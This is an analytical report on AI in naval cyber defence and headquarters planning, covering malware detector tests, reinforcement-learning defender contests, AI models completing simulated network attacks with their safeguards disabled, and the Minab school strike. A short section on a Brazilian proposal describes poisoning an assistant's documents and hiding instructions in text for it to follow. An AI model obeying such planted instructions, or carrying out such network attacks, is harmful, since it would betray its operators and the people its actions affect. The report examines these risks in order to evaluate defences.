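The most detailed public test of security products for the US Navy is Artificial Intelligence Applications to Autonomous Cybersecurity (AI ATAC), a series of three prize challenges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the first for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command. It tested tools that detect malware.

The researchers tested eight tools on 100,000 files. Half of the files were malicious, including about 1,000 programs that had never circulated before. Vendors entered four learned detectors that run on each computer, and the researchers added two signature-based detectors as a baseline. The other two tools were a learned detector that inspects files crossing the network and a learned algorithm from another company.

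For each trial, they delivered one file to a fresh virtual computer, waited about 90 seconds, opened or ran the file, and waited again. This gave each tool a chance to recognise the file before and after it ran. Running the 800,000 trials one after another would have taken about four and a half years, but testing each tool took about 15 hours with some 2,000 virtual computers running in parallel.

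| Detector | All malware detected | Known malicious programs detected | Never-before-seen malicious programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four learned tools on the computer | 45–51% | 60–88% | 28–46% |
| Two signature-based tools | 49% and 65% | 68% and 77% | About 4% each |
| Learned network detector | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Separately supplied learned algorithm | 60% | 94% | 60% |

Machine learning greatly improved detection of new malware, against which signatures were nearly useless. But even combined, the eight tools missed about 23% of the new malicious programs. Results also varied widely by file type. One machine-learning tool caught 79% of malicious programs but none of the malicious PDFs, web pages or Office documents.

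The tools also differed in speed. The four machine-learning tools on the computer took from less than a second to 55 seconds to detect a typical malicious file after delivery. One signature-based tool took about 4 seconds, and the other waited until the file ran and then took about 9 seconds. In earlier work, the network detector had needed more than four minutes, which is long enough for an intruder to move on, and it could not quarantine a file immediately.

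Bridges and colleagues found near-perfect precision, meaning that almost every alert was real. That result depends on the test having as many malicious files as harmless ones. Among the tools on the computer, the one with the most false alarms wrongly flagged about 0.39% of harmless files. Bridges and colleagues assume elsewhere that a computer receives 50,000 files a year, about 580 of them malicious. With that mix, the tool would raise roughly 260 real alerts and 193 false ones a year, for a precision of 57%. If only five of the 50,000 files were malicious, about 1% of its alerts would be real, much as in the million-event example.

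The researchers ranked the tools by simulating the first-year cost of using each one on a single computer. They counted equipment, computing, the time to check alerts, and up to $1,000 of damage for each malicious file. The totals ran from about $206,000 for the better signature-based tool to $357,000 for the other one, with the four learned tools between $291,000 and $333,000. Nearly all of this was damage from missed or late detections. The researchers consider the totals too high because the simulation treats every computer as meeting new malware independently, whereas modern tools share their detections.

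The ranking is more useful than the totals, but it depends on the assumed damage. If 1% of malware were new and each new file could do about $35,500 of damage, the learned tools would begin to rank above signatures. A navy has good reason to expect malware written specially for it, and $35,500 is very little compared with a warship unable to fight. Learned detection therefore looks worth having alongside signatures, even though signatures ranked higher under the study's original assumptions.

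A navy can draw only limited conclusions from this test. The researchers did not check the labels on their files or confirm that the malware ran as intended. The test allowed no internet connection, which excluded tools that need one, though these conditions may be closer to those on a ship with a poor link than to those in an office. The vendors took part on condition of anonymity, so a buyer cannot look up how a particular product performed. The results are also at least three years old.

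An earlier test by much the same team gave similar results. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four commercial tools on 3,536 files for an unnamed organisation. The tools detected between 34% and 55% of the malware, and combining a tool on the computer with one on the network raised this to about 60%. All four missed the same 37% of the malware, including every polyglot, a file that works as more than one file type. Commercial testers, however, were reporting that products detected nearly everything. The tests probably differed in difficulty, so a navy can learn little from a vendor's claim of 99% detection unless it knows which files the testers used.

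The second AI ATAC challenge covered detecting attack campaigns on a network, and the third covered software that helps security staff coordinate their response.

### CAGE and learned defenders

A more ambitious approach is to train software to run the whole defence. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes defence-funded research on self-defending military platforms. The stated goal of that research is fully autonomous cyber defence. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and adjusts its choices to raise that score.

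Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States support the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE), a series of public contests for such defenders. The second contest used a simulated network of 13 computers in three zones. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes how the attacker starts among the users' computers and must work through an office zone to reach an operational server. The defender receives only four bits of information about each computer. The fourth contest, in 2024, divided a larger network among five defenders that could communicate only a little.

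The fourth contest deducts points when simulated users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. It also deducts one point each time a defender orders a computer restored from a clean copy, so the best possible score is zero. Rice and colleagues tested the two leading defenders whose code is public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which scored about −191 and −131.

Both defenders did far worse when Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker to take control of computers faster and spend more of its time doing damage. KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL's to −843, about six times the usual losses. The attacker had different priorities but used the same kinds of action as before, and a real opponent could change much more.

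*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a milder test on the second contest's network. The paper's defenders did about as well as an earlier learned defender when they faced two attackers not used in training. But these attackers were variations on the contest's two scripted ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the defenders would handle unfamiliar tactics.

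Small differences in CAGE scores mean little. KEEP makes some choices at random, so two identical copies can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 simulated attacks. The gap between first and second place on the contest's leaderboard was only 4.65 points. Scores varied even more when Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times using a lightly repaired version of its published method, ranging from −190 to −317. A navy would therefore have to test the particular trained version it planned to install.

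The score also reflects the contest's penalty rules, not just the quality of the defence. If a defender is still busy with one action, the simulator silently discards its next order but still deducts points if that order was a restoration. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple set of rules whose restorations were correct 65% of the time, compared with 46% for KEEP. The rules scored 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of that penalty. When the researchers held each order until the defender was free, they could no longer distinguish the two methods' scores.

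The 46% figure also means that more than half of KEEP's restorations were unnecessary by its own standard. CAGE deducts a point for a mistaken restoration, which would perhaps also lose some users' work. The published scores don't reflect how much worse a mistake could be on a ship, where restarting the generator controls unnecessarily could black out the radar during an attack. The simulated networks also contain far fewer ambiguous events than real defenders have to sort through, and their attackers follow scripts.

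Researchers have begun adding language models to these defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the first combination of language-model and reinforcement-learning defenders in the fourth CAGE contest. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that relies on a reinforcement-learned response policy in live use. Until someone tests such a defender on real shipboard equipment, CAGE is useful for developing ideas and finding faults, but its scores cannot justify giving the defender control of a ship's networks.

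### How testers assess a ship's cyber survivability

Cyber survivability is a ship's ability to continue its mission during a cyber attack and to recover afterwards. American testers usually examine it in two ways. In a cooperative assessment, they work with the system's operators to look for weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) tries to disrupt the mission while the crew defends. A serious assessment measures whether the red team got in, whether the crew noticed the attack, how long recovery took and whether the ship could still fight.

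Weaknesses are common across American military systems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems across all the services. It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, it had rated 30% of systems as survivable. The share was higher in 2025, but with only 12 systems, chance could easily explain the difference.

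The Ford's case shows how hard it is to test a whole ship. In March 2024 the Navy ran cyber tests on the carrier at the pier, including some of its industrial control systems. It tested the Ship Self-Defense System separately, at a shore site that was not accredited for cyber testing. The Navy believes it now has enough data, but DOT&E disagrees and wants a test with the ship under way.

DOT&E has the better argument here. A ship at the pier may be taking electricity from shore, with its engines stopped and much of its combat system idle. Testers can learn whether an intruder can reach a controller, but they learn less about what happens when that controller fails while the ship is moving at speed, or whether a busy crew would notice. The Navy's reluctance is understandable, since a test that disabled the engines could endanger the ship. Better facilities for testing industrial control systems,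 which DOT&E also wants, would reduce that risk.

Testing seems to have been more complete on the Zumwalt class of destroyers. According to Defence Blog's *US Navy evaluates Zumwalt destroyer's combat readiness*, testers assessed both ordinary computer networks and industrial control systems between November 2022 and March 2023, and DOT&E considered the tests adequate. This means the tests produced enough evidence, but the ship may still have done badly. DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* confirms that the result is classified.

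These assessments can miss weaknesses because programmes sometimes place networks or subsystems off-limits to cyber testers. Skilled red teams are also scarce, and in fiscal 2023 DOT&E asked for more of them as military commands made their exercises more realistic. It also reported that relatively simple cyber attacks using radio signals had caused critical disruptions to missions. Ships face that risk even when they are off the internet, because they depend on radio links at sea.

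### Attackers with AI models

AI models have made skilled attacks much easier to attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

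By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy has stronger security than the April network, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had gone through a security review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50 in computing.

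The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use in cyber attacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore does not show how often a detector would have caught the models, or whether a crew could have stopped them in time. The target was also not a ship with engine controls and a combat system.

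The safeguards should only partly reassure a navy, because a hostile state may have models without any. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that they might take longer to match the latest jumps. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

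For ships, that means repeating old tests. The Ford's pierside test took place two years before any model completed even AISI's easier network, so it cannot show how the carrier would fare against an attacker using current models. The same models, carefully controlled, could also help make up for the shortage of red teams by testing land-based copies of a ship's networks, where a mistake would not cut power to a real ship.

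## Planning tools and language models in naval headquarters

Staff at a fleet headquarters have days to decide where a ship should be next week, while the ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to a missile. The staff gather reports on enemy forces, weather, fuel and the condition of their own ships, compare several plans and write orders. Planning tools help them find and combine this information. Some now include a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

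### How headquarters work differs

Headquarters tools take in more kinds of data than a combat management system does. The US Naval Research Laboratory's PROTEUS combines worldwide vessel data from many sources so analysts can search for ships that meet conditions they set (GovCIO Media & Research, *Navy Lab's PROTEUS Provides AI-Powered Maritime Awareness*).

Staff also have more time, and can check facts that a tactical action officer would have to accept. American planners still allow 72 hours to prepare a day's air sorties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of the information they need is in slides and in spreadsheets that each unit lays out differently. CSET considers access to this information a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

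Headquarters planners face less definite questions than whether an interceptor can reach a missile, which physics largely determines. They may need to predict whether an enemy squadron will leave port, which depends on what its commander decides. In separate guidance for commanders, CSET warns that nobody has accurate models of such choices, that combat data are scarce, and that deception can distort the data that exist.

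Plans are also harder to score than radar labels, which are right or wrong, because a staff carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. Even a poor plan looks good if the enemy stays in port. Testers can ask experienced officers whether a plan is workable, but this measures agreement with experts, as did the comparison of a threat-ranking algorithm with 17 officers.

### One request to a language-model assistant

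If a staff officer asks an AI assistant for ways to escort five merchant ships through a strait next Tuesday, the assistant first searches the headquarters' documents. A common method converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the request, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the search may give it just 20 passages. If 30 reports matter, the assistant omits at least ten of them, however good the ranking is. It also omits any report stored in a system it cannot search.

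The search can also return outdated reports, because it matches them by meaning, regardless of age. A two-year-old report on a missile battery beside the strait may match the request better than yesterday's note that the battery has moved. Sorting by date helps, but a report written yesterday may repeat an observation from 2019.

Next, the model drafts an assessment from the passages. It may invent facts, for example by supplying a missile range that no report contains, or by citing a report for a claim that isn't in it. CSET warns in its guidance that language models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications. Even a low error rate matters in a long document. If a draft contains 60 factual statements and each has an independent 2% chance of being invented, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is.

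The model then proposes courses of action, such as one convoy by day, two smaller convoys by night, or a delay until more escorts arrive. Conventional software should calculate the fuel and timing, since these have right answers and language models sometimes get arithmetic wrong. Having three options does not protect the officer from an error they all share, such as assuming that the battery is still where it was two years ago.

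Finally, the staff review the draft. Each kind of error needs a different check:

| Error | Where it usually enters | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted report | Search | A separate search, including systems the assistant cannot reach |
| Stale data | Search, or the database itself | Finding out when someone last observed each fact, and looking for newer evidence |
| Invented fact | Draft assessment or courses of action | Comparing each statement with its source |

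Comparing 60 statements with their sources takes three hours at three minutes each. If one of the statements is invented, an officer who has time to check only 20, chosen at random, has a one-in-three chance of finding it.

Omissions are harder to find, because a missing report leaves no statement to check. Babick raises this problem about summaries of ships' logs in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*. An executive officer (the second in command) who cannot see the source data cannot tell whether the summary omits something important.

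### Maven in the war with Iran

The best-documented headquarters tool is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. All the American services use it, not only the Navy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software labels possible targets, and people check the labels. Another algorithm ranks the forces that could strike each target.

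Language models, originally Anthropic's Claude, let Maven's users ask questions about documents in ordinary language and build their own assistants. After a contract dispute in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and any replacement model will need new tests.

The war began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible without it. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools were turning hours or days of work into seconds and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop reported that he did not name the tools.

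Accounts of Claude's role in targeting differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps people operate Maven's other parts. The narrower description is more plausible, since Maven could detect and rank targets before it had a language model.

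The evidence for Maven's speed is stronger than the evidence for its accuracy. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That result shows how much work the team could do, but not how often it chose the right targets. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

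### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026).

The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Early in planning, intelligence staff compile the lists of possible targets and of protected sites such as schools. The officers who match weapons to targets, give legal advice and write the orders all depend on those lists.

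An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The planners therefore had outdated data and lacked the one report that would have corrected it. Both problems predated Maven's language model by years.

The software's contribution is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from outdated information. In September, however, Torpey cited a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed several preventable failures, including overreliance on AI, which would be a case of automation bias.

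According to the Chinese summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

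These accounts could both be true if they concern different staff or different software. The unreleased review might settle the question. The accounts show that staff using a planning tool need to agree on who checks the age of its data, and that a warning is of little use if hurried staff can skip it. None of the accounts suggests that a language model invented the target.

### What the US Navy has and what it plans

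The Navy approved its Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence in July 2026. *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (U.S. Navy, 2026) lists six goals, including adopting AI faster, improving data, and letting people at the lowest possible level decide which risks to accept.

The Navy's data and AI strategy is built around a five-step process called the Bits2Effects Cycle. According to Barrett (2026), in *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI*, the first steps are to automatically save data from sensors and weapons, move it off ships even when communications are poor, and automate the security markings that control who may see it. Later steps turn the data into analysis and then decisions, and lessons from the results feed back into the cycle.

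The strategy's main measure is Mean Time to Effect, the time from capturing new data to producing a military response or adaptation. It measures only speed, so a staff could improve its score by checking less. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* that the strategy puts measurable effects on missions ahead of demonstrations. That is a good aim, but it requires measuring how often the faster decisions are right.

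The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the strategy calls for language models and AI agents on warships, and for sailors to build their own applications with them. An agent is software that carries out a series of steps, often using other programs. The strategy also adopts the Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. This may be reasonable for a tool that summarises maintenance records, where a mistake usually wastes some time, but it is much harder to defend for a tool that helps choose targets.

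According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the Navy is to set up an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. The council will rank proposed uses of AI and approve in advance any wartime changes to the rules on sharing data and deploying AI. The Navy also aims to double its number of qualified data and AI specialists by late fiscal 2029.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for chatbots and similar software, reached 1.5 million daily users across the department in June 2026. It added a military version of ChatGPT on 31 August. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that this version may handle controlled unclassified information, which excludes classified war plans. One Navy AI program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, but there are no public figures on the quality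 of the plans. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes a company that is working with the Navy to put its assistants on submarines and warships.

The Naval Research Laboratory is developing SAGE, the Sentry Agentic Framework. Captain Randy Cruz, who commands the laboratory, told a forum hosted by The Washington Times (2026) that SAGE is an environment where AI systems can "kind of talk to each other". It is meant to combine many types of information into a picture that one person can manage. Cruz said the laboratory uses exercises to see how such tools work, but he gave no results.

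### The DASH experiments

The nearest measured evidence comes from the US Air Force rather than a navy. In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments with Canada and the United Kingdom called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force account, gives results from the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September.

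Six company teams and one Air Force team tried their tools with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. The task was to propose courses of action, such as moving aircraft to different bases. Another example was finding several routes by which a bomber could reach a target, and the refuelling, reconnaissance and other support each route needed.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
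| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

This comparison favours the software because it compares the best tool with people's overall results. Henley does not give the other tools' scores, identify the judges or report the number of plans, so 97% could mean 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. Surprisingly, trained operators produced workable plans less than half the time, perhaps because the task was unfamiliar or the standard unusually strict.

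One participant called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. If an officer spends 10 minutes checking and finishing a plan that took 1 minute to generate, the job takes 11 minutes instead of 19. That saves 42% of the time, which is useful but much less than the 95% saved on generation alone.

There is a similar figure for another planning tool, Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a Breaking Defense item that planning teams using the tool analysed a mission 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. This is weak evidence, because the item promotes an e-book from Scale AI, an AI company, and does not name the organisation that ran the test.

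The DASH simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects themselves, such as an airfield closure. The organisers monitored the tools for invented or irrelevant output and found none, but they still consider it a risk, especially with models that have not learned military jargon.

None of the tasks Henley describes involved ships, and a fleet plan may have to remain workable for days. A navy could run a similar experiment on convoy planning at little cost. The same officers would plan with and without the tool, and judges would rate the plans without knowing which ones were made with it.

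### Working without a network link

A headquarters ashore can use models that run in large data centres, but a ship may lose its connection to them because of a fault, a satellite's position or enemy interference. It may also stop transmitting on purpose, since an enemy can locate it by its signals. Babick concludes that shipboard AI must run on the ship's own hardware, and that a system which fails when the network drops "has no place at sea". This requirement is right for anything the crew needs in a fight, but probably too strict for paperwork that can wait a day.

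Running a language model locally on a ship limits its size. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) needs about 140 gigabytes of memory if each takes two bytes. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, which reduces the total to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Even then, a model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, and a ship has limited space, power and cooling for the processors. Test results for a large model ashore therefore do not apply to the smaller one on board.

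Updating the model is slow too. Over a two-megabit-per-second link, sending a 35-gigabyte model takes about 39 hours if nothing else uses the link. Sending a thousand 20-kilobyte reports takes 80 seconds. A ship can therefore keep its documents much more current than its model. If it stops transmitting, it can still receive broadcasts but cannot request a report it lacks. The assistant should at least display when its documents were last updated.

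Crews and staffs also have to be able to work without the assistant. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen expects small staffs with AI agents to produce better options faster than large traditional staffs, but stresses that people must be able to take control if networks fail. A small staff may find this difficult because it no longer has the people who used to do the work by hand.

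### A Brazilian proposal

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, outline a concept for an assistant for Brazil's navy, army and air force. They have not built a prototype. A coordinating program would divide each request among specialised agents, each with access to limited data and tools. Brazil could run the system with openly available models on its own computers.

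The agents' freedom would depend on the task. For administrative work, they could search non-sensitive data fairly freely and write reports. In combat, they could only raise alerts and make suggestions. A person would have to approve any recommendation that affected operational systems or weapons.

Braga and colleagues also consider attacks on the assistant. An enemy might corrupt the documents the assistant searches, or hide instructions in a text for the assistant to follow. In research they cite, attacks on groups of cooperating agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when the agents lacked adequate safeguards.

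One proposal is to test a future prototype of a planning assistant in a simulated exercise. Testers would measure the time saved, agreement with experts' plans, resistance to attack, how often people overruled the assistant and how long approval took. They would also count how many recommendations came with a complete trail of evidence, and check whether performance fell on longer tasks, as it tends to with language-model agents.

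These tests would be much more informative than the two figures from DASH, but they would not directly measure omissions. A recommendation can cite every source it used and still omit the most important report. Testers could measure omissions by placing a decisive report among thousands of others and counting how often the assistant finds it.

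## Three naval misidentifications and what caused them

Testers can count a planning assistant's omissions because they know the right answer in advance. Investigators of a real misidentification also know the right answer, and they may have the ship's recordings. Official investigations of three American cases are at least partly public. The crew of the frigate Stark judged an attacker harmless in 1987, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter in 1988, and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook friendly fighters for missiles in 2024.

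What the equipment recorded, what it displayed, what the crew believed and what officers ordered can all differ. If the recording is wrong, the sensors or software need repair, but if it is right and the order is wrong, the fault lies in the display, the crew's interpretation of it or the officers' decision.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 people and wounded 21, according to Crane's Navy article *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (2019). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), a paper from the research programme that followed, wrongly gives the number of deaths as 27.

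According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar aircraft warned the USS Stark of an approaching Iraqi Mirage at 8 p.m. local time. The warning reached the ship as track 2202 on a data link, relayed by a destroyer in port in Bahrain. The track and the aircraft type were correct, so the crew had good information about what the aircraft could do, but the captain wrongly judged that it was not a threat and did not engage it. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its aircraft regularly attacked ships serving Iran, so an armed Iraqi jet over the Gulf was a common sight.

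The Iraqi pilot also seems to have made a mistake. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he was confident his target was inside a zone where Iraq treated all ships as hostile. American officials said tracking data from the Stark, the radar aircraft and two other ships put the frigate 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes its conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship against the first hit. The investigators accused the captain of "laxness", and the Navy let him and his weapons officer resign without courts-martial. A House of Representatives committee also investigated but interviewed only enlisted sailors.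 The Naval Institute gives more weight to Sharp's inquiry because its investigators cross-examined everyone involved.

Sharp's conclusion is about what the system could do, not how likely it was to succeed. Even with a fully alert crew, the ship's defence might have failed because of a late detection or a missed shot.

After the attack, revised rules for American commanders in the Gulf stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. This made a repeat of the Stark attack less likely, but also made it easier to shoot at something harmless. The investigators of the next case listed the Stark attack among the reasons the captain decided to fire.

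### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, and its computers had recorded the engagement on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the tapes with what the crew said they had seen:

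| | Recorded data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Steady climb, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots in the last minute | 445 to 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Also Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Position | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Leaving the airway and moving into an attack position |

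Sailors on the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing with a Mode III reply. The sensors on the Vincennes were therefore correct, and the errors occurred later.

### How the airliner became an F-14

The first label came from a standing order. American ships in the Gulf were to identify every track from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", so an operator gave Flight 655 that label as it crossed the coast. (The general in charge of the region later ordered a correction to this instruction.)

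The F-14 label came from a console setting. The ship's main system matched each IFF reply to a track, and for Flight 655 it recorded only Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor also had a separate control unit, which displayed replies from a distance that he set by hand. He selected Flight 655 as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the aircraft moved toward the ship, but the unit kept displaying replies from around the airport.

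A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered the ship's query. The atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the reply could reach the Vincennes. The supervisor saw a Mode II code on his unit and announced a possible F-14. Another sailor then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens. From then on, the screens showed the crew's guess, and someone looking at them could not tell it from a measurement.

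The crew had some reason to expect an F-14. According to the investigation, one had flown from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and on three of the last four days the patrol had begun at about 0700 UTC. Flight 655 was the only one of the airport's ten scheduled airline flights that day due to leave in the morning. It should have left at 0620 but took off at 0647. Most of the departures expected that day were airliners, but in that hour a fighter was perhaps as likely. The supervisor checked the airline schedule but did not match the aircraft to Flight 655.

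One officer jumped up and told the captain, William Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed it up.

### The altitude reports

Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens that could show a track's identity, course and speed but not its current altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. During the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, repeatedly reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing.

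The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same readout in front of him but passed on the reports without checking them. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was mostly dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The ship had just made a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the compartment.

Fogarty's team could not fully explain the false reports. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a situation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The investigation also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or read the wrong figure himself. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away, so a sailor counting down ranges of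 "twelve, eleven, ten" would have seemed to be describing a dive.

One of the recollections of 7,800 feet has a clearer origin, since it matches the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit. This helps explain the crew's later statements but not the reports they made before firing.

### Track 4474

The Vincennes's system first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes's software correctly matched the two tracks, keeping the number 4131 and dropping 4474. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 nautical miles away.

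Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, writes in his history *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was accurate but described a different aircraft from the one he meant. Fogarty, however, concludes in his report that the tracks were not mixed up, because no two aircraft shared the track number 4131 at the time.

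These accounts are compatible, because the software can handle track numbers correctly while a person asks about an outdated one. The recorded data also partly support Cox's version. About two minutes before the missiles left the ship, an operator briefly selected the distant jet, whose speed was 448 knots, close to the false speeds the crew remembered. But the jet was still above 11,000 feet, and the investigation's timeline does not include the question from Rogers. The tapes cannot settle the matter, because the analysts could not extract what Rogers, his air defence adviser or the tactical action officer had selected on their displays. The mix-up probably explains the false speed better than the false altitude.

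### Would correct information have stopped the shot?

Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had permission to engage at 20 nautical miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. His own missiles became less effective at shorter ranges, and his ship was already within range of the missiles he feared the aircraft was carrying.

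The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the reported altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a partly military airfield during a gun battle and had not answered any warnings. Crowe also argued that without the F-14 report, the crew would still have had a contact labelled "assumed hostile" and would probably have acted the same way.

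The pilot's silence was weak evidence, though, because the ship broadcast its warnings on emergency frequencies, and the investigation concluded that he was probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to those frequencies. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, and an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer the ones addressed to an "Iranian fighter".

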